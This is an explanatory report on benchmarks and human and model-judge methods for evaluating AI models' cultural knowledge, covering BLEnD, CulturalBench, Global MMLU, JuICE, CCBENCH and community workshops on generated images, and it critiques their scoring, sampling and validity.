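| Morocco, Arabic | 32.0 | 47.8 |

A low score in the local language can mean that the model lacks knowledge of the custom or handles the language badly. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tried to separate the two in about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' consistently greater proficiency in English hid a nearly universal advantage of using the local language to recall local knowledge. A test in English alone can therefore miss local knowledge that a model has.

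Some of the gaps also come from the scoring. The program reduces words to their basic forms and then checks for exact matches, but reducing words this way is difficult in languages with many word endings. When one team had people check its Persian answers, they scored the system 18 percentage points higher than the program did. Ousidhoum and colleagues decided not to give credit for similar meanings because a croissant for breakfast is not the same answer as cake. Scoring errors may explain part of Morocco's low result in Arabic, but they are less likely to explain why Morocco also scored 34 points below Singapore when both sets of answers were in English.

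The teams' methods brought limited gains. The winner of the short-answer track had GPT-5.2 consult documents about the region before answering, but its average only matched that of GPT-4.1, an older model, with a plain instruction. Another team had a general model debate with models chosen for the continent and the country. It scored higher than GPT-4.1 for Irish (54.8 percent against 41.0) and for Singapore's Tamil (79.2 against 65.2), but lower on average overall. Looking up documents helped a third team with Ethiopia and Japan but sometimes hurt its results for Britain and the United States. In multiple choice, the winning team combined step-by-step reasoning, voting and debate, and beat GPT-4.1 by about two points.

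Results on the original BLEnD questions, whose answers are public, were much less believable. The short-answer winner scored 100 percent for China and 97.8 percent for Ethiopia, while GPT-4.1 got 35.4 percent on the Ethiopian questions in Amharic. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on the published data. The winning system also looked up documents, so it may have found the answers in them. Its scores in English and in the local language were identical or nearly identical for every place, which is more likely if it had seen the answers than if it relied on real cultural knowledge.

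### CulturalBench and the problem of elimination

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for questions that models get wrong. They built on *CulturalTeaming* (2024), in which 45 people wrote 252 questions during one-hour workshops. Contributors start with something they know about their own culture, for example that Singaporeans reserve seats with a packet of tissues. A chatbot turns this into a question with four options. Contributors then try the question on a model and revise it to make it harder, for instance by adding a negative.

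Five people from the region check each question and may choose several options. A question stays only if at least four of them agree on an answer. This left 1,696 of more than 3,000 questions, covering 45 countries and regions.

OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, scored 89.6 percent in multiple choice, close to the human score of 92.4 percent. But a model can do well in this format by eliminating options. Chiu and colleagues wrote a program that did not use the question and picked the option whose embedding was most similar to that of the country's name. It got 40.4 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions look vulnerable to the same method, since a model can pick kimchi for South Korea without any information about school lunches.

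The harder version of CulturalBench presents each option as a separate true-or-false question, and the model must get all four right. Random guessing succeeds 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent, of the time. o1's score fell to 61.4 percent. Chiu and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models had been guessing, but the stricter scoring probably explains part of the drops. If a model judged 88.5 percent of the statements correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all four right 0.885⁴, or about 61 percent, of the time.

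Questions with several correct answers show a weakness more clearly. People in China use both chopsticks and spoons, for example, so a model that accepts only chopsticks gets that question wrong. The models averaged 49.6 percent accuracy on questions with one correct answer and 20.9 percent on those with more than one. For people, the difference was only 6.1 points. Generated stories show a similar flattening.

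Because contributors selected the questions for difficulty, the scores do not measure how often a model makes mistakes on ordinary questions. The selection could also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because the writing platform used them. Even so, GPT-4o did better than other companies' models in every region.

### A standard exam in translation

Developers often measure a model's ability in other languages by translating an English test. A common choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators examine 50 questions from each subject. They found that 28 percent of the 2,850 questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the culture labels the annotators assigned, 86.5 percent were Western and 1.1 percent African. The "moral scenarios"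 subject requires judgments by the moral standards of the United States, even when the questions are translated into Swahili.

The 28 percent includes questions that aren't about culture in the usual sense. Over half of these questions needed only geographic knowledge. About 45 percent, or roughly 12.5 percent of the whole sample, needed cultural knowledge, either alone or with another kind.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest of the exam. The rankings on the sensitive questions differed from those on the full sample by an average of 5.7 rank changes, compared with 3.4 for the other questions. They conclude that translated exams distort rankings. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the other questions make up 72 percent of the full sample and are bound to agree with it more closely. The sensitive set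 is also smaller, which makes its rankings noisier.

Singh and colleagues' version of the exam covers 42 languages, and people translated or corrected the questions in many of them. This removes clumsy wording, but a question about American history still tests knowledge of American history, even in flawless Yoruba. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate scores for the culturally sensitive questions and the rest.

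Translation affects the SemEval questions differently. Irish and Basque residents supplied their own answers, but people elsewhere chose the questions. CulturalBench let contributors choose their subjects, and 39 percent of the questions from Italy were about food, while 24 percent of those from Israel were about religion. Shared questions make countries easier to compare, but Myung and colleagues removed questions that applied to a single country, which leaves out practices unique to one people.

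### Which tests are close to solved

Two newer tests avoid translation. *MSQA* (2026) uses short factual questions written in each language, and *PUMA* (2026) tests knowledge of Polish culture with images and documents. The table compares results from 2026.

| Test | Model or system | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval, multiple choice | GPT-5-mini with voting and debate | 94.8 |
| *PUMA* | Claude Fable 5 | 78.0 |
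| *PUMA* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.7 |
| SemEval, short answers | GPT-5.2 with documents | 59.5 |
| *MSQA* | GPT-5.5 | 55.6 |
| *MSQA* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 |

AI models are close to solving multiple-choice tests about everyday customs, and had nearly solved the easy version of CulturalBench in 2024. The other tests still leave room for improvement, although the 16-point difference between two Anthropic models on PUMA suggests that models may soon solve that test too.

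The short-answer scores may be closer to a good human score than they look. When BLEnD asked about street food in Azerbaijan, all five residents named only doner kebab. A sixth resident who answered *qutab*, a stuffed flatbread, would get no credit. Nobody can tell how far 59.5 percent is from a good human score without knowing how other residents would do.

Averages also hide large differences between languages. On MSQA, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 35.5 and 67.8 depending on the language. The next version, Opus 4.7, improved in several languages but fell from 43.9 to 11.3 in another. It may have declined to answer more often, which also lowers scores on tests of this type. It is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge.

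### Whose answers count as the country's

Five people are a very small sample of a country. In BLEnD, the five Ethiopian annotators were all men under 40, and four had a master's degree. Two of the five named running as a popular weekend activity for a family with a child. Mothers in a village might have answered differently. Three of the five North Koreans had spent less than half their lives in the country. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that annotators sometimes came from the same locality and that the data do not fully represent any region.

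A test can use units smaller than a country, as BLEnD does with West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria. But each additional unit requires more annotators, and people within West Java also differ from one another.

Treating the most popular answer as correct is also a problem, because its lead can be small. On average, only 3.16 of the five respondents gave the top answer in BLEnD. For street food in China, roasted sausage got three votes and barbecue got two, so one different respondent could have changed the answer key. This has a limited effect on BLEnD's scores, because the short-answer test accepts barbecue and the multiple-choice test cannot offer it as a wrong option.

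CulturalBench drops questions on which residents disagree. More than 40 percent of the questions that reached them failed to get the required four matching votes. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it limits the test mostly to customs on which people agree. A question about whether tofu pudding is sweet or salty in China would probably be dropped. The filter also tends to raise the human score, since people from a region will usually agree with answers that nearly all the residents chose.

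### Culture and trivia

Zhou and colleagues think there is a more basic problem than sampling. Many datasets record culture as statements, often collected from online discussions, that a group widely accepts a certain belief. Their objection starts from how people come to associate habits with groups. Saying "pop" for a fizzy drink can mark a speaker as someone from the American Midwest. Once people notice this, they form the separate belief that "Midwesterners say pop", which can persist after the habit fades. Descriptions of "authentic" Pittsburghers, for example, still draw on the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or universities.

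Researchers who collect what people say about a culture therefore collect mainly stereotypes and miss habits that nobody comments on. The meaning of a word or custom also depends on the situation. In a test, "bird" probably suggests a robin, but at an American Thanksgiving dinner it suggests a turkey. A list of isolated facts leaves out this context and stays the same while the culture changes.

The argument about stereotypes applies most directly to facts gathered from the web or from other models. Myung and colleagues avoided relying on outsiders' beliefs by asking people about their own countries. But people still have to generalise when they say what is common in their country. Two of the five South Koreans were in their fifties, so their answers about school cafeterias may have come from distant memories or from what they had heard since.

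Ousidhoum and colleagues accept that national borders are a narrow way to define culture, but defend the choice because it makes collecting answers in many places feasible. Once researchers have the answers, they can score any number of models with little extra effort. The same reply also always gets the same score, which a model judge would not guarantee.

Fixed tests also reveal plain ignorance. In 2024, GPT-4 named "Ruslan Cfrov" as Azerbaijan's most famous basketball player, although no famous player has that name. It sometimes answered questions about Azerbaijan in Turkish, and it kept answering questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, a well-known local dish. The format of a test affects how large such gaps appear more than whether it finds them. Models scored higher on BLEnD's multiple-choice test than on its short-answer test, but they did well or badly on almost the same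 countries in both (a correlation of 0.98 when both tests were in English).

This defence is convincing for low scores but much weaker for high ones. A model that cannot name a common Ethiopian food is unlikely to write well about an Ethiopian wedding, but one that can may still describe the wrong dish being served there, as the questions in *TALES* showed. The test is also repeatable only for a limited time, because a published answer key can end up in the next model's training data. Researchers can keep some answers private or collect new ones, but both make the test more expensive.

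Zhou and colleagues would keep these datasets, but they prefer localization, which would tie each test to a particular application. If a program buys groceries for people who follow religious dietary laws, its developers need to know whether it will order something forbidden, and a fixed list of products could test that well. For a health chatbot, however, an answer key with one right answer per country could reward the guesses about a patient's culture that Zhou and colleagues warn against.

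## Judging open-ended answers and images

Most of what people ask AI systems for, such as a story, a plan or a picture, has no single right answer, so evaluators cannot grade it with an answer key. Somebody has to judge whether the result fits the culture. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that members of the culture should make this judgment and help decide what counts as a good result. They call this thick evaluation. A thin evaluation checks only what an outsider could verify, such as the shape of a famous building.

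The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous in *Thick Description*. In Ryle's example, two boys each quickly close their right eye. One has a twitch, and the other is sending a secret signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice. A thin description covers only the movement, while a thick one includes the shared code that makes one of the movements a wink.

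An AI system's answer can pass a fact check and still misrepresent a culture. *JuICE* (2026), a study of long answers from language models, cites a passage about Korean funerals that mentions *han*. A web search supports the claim that *han* is a distinctively Korean idea of collective grief and sorrow. But the passage presents *han* as a feeling about mourning the dead, when it is a diffuse, historical sentiment that goes far beyond funerals. The researchers found 2,122 sentences in which a web search supported a cultural claim but the passage still contained an error that readers from the country had confirmed.

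### What people in South Asia looked for

Qadri and colleagues worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. The participants suggested prompts about their own lives, commented individually on the resulting pictures, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers sorted the complaints into five kinds.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong form |
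| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never show a beach |
| Specificity | Women in Pakistan wear long dresses and hijabs in a more Arab style |
| Coherence | Women at a press club, where they would go to protest, wear jewellery as if for a picnic |
| Connotation | All the men in Pakistan have beards, which matches a Western stereotype |

A grader could identify the first fault with an answer key, since there is only one Lotus Tower. Recognizing the others requires someone who knows the place, and even that person may be unable to explain what is wrong. Several participants, for example, could say only that a picture had "a vibe".

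### How JuICE tested model judges

Workshops are slow, so developers often use a model judge instead. *JuICE* tested how many cultural errors such judges catch. Three models wrote stories, ideas and how-to advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Each country had 150 answers in English, and the last three each had another 150 in their main language, for a total of 1,050. Another model then corrected the grammar so that small slips would not dominate the results.

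The 44 annotators were native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country. In the first stage, two of them independently read each answer, highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Two model judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. In the second stage, each annotator checked the other's marks, and both checked the models' marks. The researchers kept a mark only if everyone who checked it agreed. After they merged marks that described the same problem, 7,470 errors remained, or about seven per answer.

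The researchers counted simple language mistakes and false statements about a culture as thin errors. Thick errors included an unnatural tone and faults like the last four in the table. A model did most of the sorting and agreed moderately with people (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.59.

Thick errors made up 46.5 percent of the errors that people found, compared with 24.0 percent for GPT-5.1 and 39.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers conclude that people are more sensitive to thick errors, but Gemini may have found more of them in total, because in the first stage it marked an average of 4.85 errors per answer and people marked 2.26. The next test is more informative because it shows whether judges find the same errors as people.

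### Precision, recall and F1

The researchers had other models search the same answers for errors, then compared their marks with the list of 7,470. They used three scores:

precision = judge's marks that match a listed error ÷ all the judge's marks

recall = listed errors that the judge marked ÷ all listed errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A judge that marked every sentence would have high recall but poor precision, and one that marked only a single obvious mistake would have the opposite problem.

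The researchers counted a mark as matching a listed error if the two passages shared more than 20 percent of their words. One listed error, from a story set in Indonesia, is "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". Many Indonesians associate a sudden strong smell of jasmine with spirits and death. If a judge marks only "The scent of jasmine", the two passages share four of nine words, or 44 percent, so the mark would count.

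| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, has a precision of about 0.465 and a recall of about 0.554, so its F1 is 2 × 0.465 × 0.554 ÷ (0.465 + 0.554), or 0.51. In answers with 100 listed errors, it would find about 55 of them and flag about 64 supposed errors that are not on the list. Some of those 64 could be real errors, because the list is incomplete.

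The list may also favour some judges. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 helped make it, and newer models from the same companies came first and second. The researchers therefore also scored the judges only on errors that people had found, and no judge caught more than 48 percent of them. The best F1 on these errors was 0.26, which is probably too low because a judge would lose precision for marking a real error that only a model had found.

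Missing context was the hardest kind of error to catch: the six best judges found only 19 to 31 percent of these errors, compared with 36 to 72 percent of language mistakes. Judges scored lowest on American answers in English and highest on Bangladeshi answers in Bengali. The Bengali answers contained many language mistakes, which are easier to spot, while 69.7 percent of the errors that people found in the American answers were thick. The difference in scores therefore does not show that models understand Bangladesh better than the United States.

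### Whether written guidance helps

When the researchers gave the judge, Gemma 4 31B, definitions and marked examples of each type of error, its recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so F1 barely changed (0.43 to 0.44). Recall rose more for thick errors (6.8 percentage points) than for thin ones (4.5 points). Examples of thin errors alone did not help, and lowered recall for four of the five thick types.

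With guidance, two Gemini models both found more of the thick cultural errors, by 10 to 12 percentage points on average, but they made enough extra unmatched marks that their F1 fell slightly. Guidance is therefore more useful when a person will check the judge's marks than when the judge's score is final, because that person can discard false alarms but will not see errors the judge didn't mark.

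### Looking for broken norms in conversations

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a narrower task, deciding whether a chatbot's reply breaks a norm from an existing collection. The paper distinguishes norms between people, such as table manners, from norms that also apply to the chatbot, such as not bringing up someone's wealth uninvited. A chatbot can break the first kind by giving bad advice and the second by the way it talks to the user.

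The researchers create 40 prompts for each norm, varying what the user wants, how the norm comes up and whether the prompt names the country. A chatbot then replies to each prompt. One model judge picks the norms relevant to the prompt, and a second decides whether the reply violates them. According to the collection, for example, guests in Egypt leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation for the host's hospitality, so advising a visitor to finish everything would count as a violation.

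When the prompt did not name a country, replies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet violated norms in 4 to 5 percent of cases, those from GPT-4o in 11 to 15 percent and those from Gemini 2 Flash in 22 to 23 percent. Naming the country lowered Gemini's rate for norms between people from 22 to 16 percent, but raised Claude's from 4 to 7 percent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and each prompt got only one reply.

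The judge's task is easier here than in *JuICE* because the judge is given the norm. But it cannot detect violations of norms missing from the collection, and it treats every listed norm as correct. An Egyptian host who likes to see a clean plate, for example, would disagree with its verdict. Cheng and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' verdicts with people's, so the rates do not measure how often users would take offence.

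### Norms hidden in health questions

Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, allow for people who reject some of their culture's norms. They invented 60 users from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. For each user, they decided at random whether the person holds each of the culture's values (+1) or does not (−1). A norm's score is the average for the values behind it:

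norm score = sum of the scores for its values ÷ number of values

One Afghan norm, hesitating to ask questions, depends on respect for authority and on politeness. A user who holds both values scores 1 and follows the norm, while a user who holds neither scores −1 and avoids it. If the user holds only one, the score is 0 and the test excludes the norm.

GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 earlier conversations for each user. The conversations show the norms through what the user says and does, without naming the culture. The model under test received this history and one of 52 health questions from real online forums. GPT-5.2 also wrote a checklist of ways to accommodate the user's preferences and graded the answer against it.

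With the history, GPT-5.2 met 6.5 percent of the checklist items for norms that users followed and 51.7 percent of those for norms they avoided. Without it, the figures were 3.5 and 47.3 percent. Most of the success with avoided norms therefore did not depend on information about the user. As in the taarof test, a model can do well where a custom does not apply by ignoring the custom. Even when the prompt stated the user's norms, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result for followed norms, at 26.7 percent.

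Varadarajan and colleagues attribute the low scores to a Western default. That fits other evidence, but the checklist may also be too demanding. An average of almost 16 norms counted for each Chinese user, and an answer about a rash can hardly address them all. Some norms also conflict with good medical advice. One is to stop taking a prescribed medicine once the symptoms fade, and a helpful answer may need to argue against that.

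The grading is uncertain too. Two people who graded 50 answers agreed with each other 74 percent of the time, while the model judge agreed with them 64 and 62 percent of the time. If these were yes-or-no verdicts, tossing a coin would produce about 50 percent agreement. The judge, GPT-5.2, also wrote the histories and checklists and took the test itself. It scored highest of the five models when they were given only the history, but it may have given higher grades to answers written in its own style.

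### A community evaluation of pictures

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, originally planned a standard test for image generators. They held three online workshops with 34 people, most of them experts in culture or AI, and asked how to measure cultural sensitivity. Participants with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test. Others found pictures "kind of off" but could not say why, which made them hard to score. The researchers dropped the standard test and developed a procedure with six steps:

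1. Evaluators write a short statement about their background.
2. The group agrees on the prompts.
3. Before seeing any pictures, evaluators write down what they expect.
4. They generate at least three pictures for each prompt.
5. They score each picture separately.
6. They discuss the results together.

On the scoring sheet, evaluators use a five-point scale to rate how well the picture matches the prompt, reflects real life and makes sense as a whole. They also record any stereotypes or demeaning connotations, how satisfied they are and how the picture makes them feel.

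To try this out, the researchers used Google's Gemini to make 312 pictures, three for each of 13 prompts in eight countries. Three people from each country, including a member of the research team, scored that country's pictures. They found stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning.

The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but called none of them demeaning. They explained that the country promotes the same idealised image to attract tourists. The Ugandans found 60 percent of their pictures demeaning. The generator drew rural poverty even for Kampala, the capital, and one evaluator feared that such pictures would keep tourists away. An automatic score like those for WORLDVIEW could count the chalets and thatched huts, but it would not show why only the Ugandans felt insulted.

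Pictures of Irish families often included alcohol, and the evaluators laughed at people "looking adoringly at a pint of Guinness". But evaluators who lived abroad reacted more negatively than those in Ireland, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced as emigrants. In Ireland, the same picture may be just a tired joke. The study had only three evaluators, so it offers a plausible reason for this difference but cannot show how common the difference is among Irish people.

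### Disagreement within a culture

Averages and majority votes can hide the most informative opinion. One picture of Switzerland showed Bavarian lederhosen. The two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only German-speaking one gave it 1, probably because they knew the region better. The rule in *JuICE* that every checker must agree could have removed this objection. As in CulturalBench, requiring agreement can remove what only people from one region or group would recognise. In the American answers, annotators confirmed only 64 percent of each other's marks.

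Some disagreements are about values, so more knowledge would not settle them. In Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop, one participant wanted pictures of women to show the traditional clothes that most women wear in the bazaar. Another replied that every picture showed the same thing and that one in four could show a woman from "a modern society". A third said that officials would want flattering pictures of the country, while the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles.

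The request for one picture in four also points to a limitation of judging answers one at a time. *JuICE* includes an example in which a football fan in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda, which is marked as a fault because beer is the norm there. The objection is reasonable for a single story. But if a developer trained a model to avoid every such fault, all the Korean fans in its stories might drink beer, and Koreans could then make the same complaint as the Irish. Evaluators can detect flattening only by comparing several answers to the same request, as Kiden and colleagues did with three pictures per prompt.

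### Cost and the choice of judges

The model calls for *Cultural Compass* cost less than $500 in total. Thick evaluation requires local partners, hours of discussion and fair pay, and Qadri and colleagues accept that this limits its scale. It also has to be repeated, because developers replace their models and customs change. The errors in *JuICE* come from older models' answers, so they can help test new judges for years but cannot measure how well a new model writes.

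A cheaper arrangement would be to have a model judge mark errors first, then have local people check its marks and look for errors it missed. *JuICE* offers some support for this, because the annotators agreed with 84 to 93 percent of the two model judges' marks. However, people may find it easier to agree that something is an error when it is pointed out than to notice it themselves, so the local reviewers should read at least some answers before seeing the judge's marks.

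The choice of evaluators also affects the result. Most of the annotators in *JuICE* came from universities. In Korea, 80 percent were under 25 and 90 percent were women, while in Bangladesh 93 percent were men. They may have missed things that would bother an older villager. Kiden and colleagues recruited evaluators through convenience sampling, and their two groups with high agreement, the Irish and the Pakistani, each consisted of women of similar age. High agreement may therefore simply reflect similarity among the evaluators. Of the three Nigerian evaluators, the two men liked a picture that the woman, the only one still living in Nigeria, found demeaning.

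Coming from a country does not always qualify someone to judge how an AI system depicts it. In the Pakistani workshop, people from different regions described different celebrations of the Nauroz festival, and one participant had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. Developers should ask people who celebrate Nauroz to judge pictures of it. Irish emigrants may be better than residents at judging pictures of Ireland shown mainly abroad, because they have to deal with the impression the pictures leave on their neighbours.
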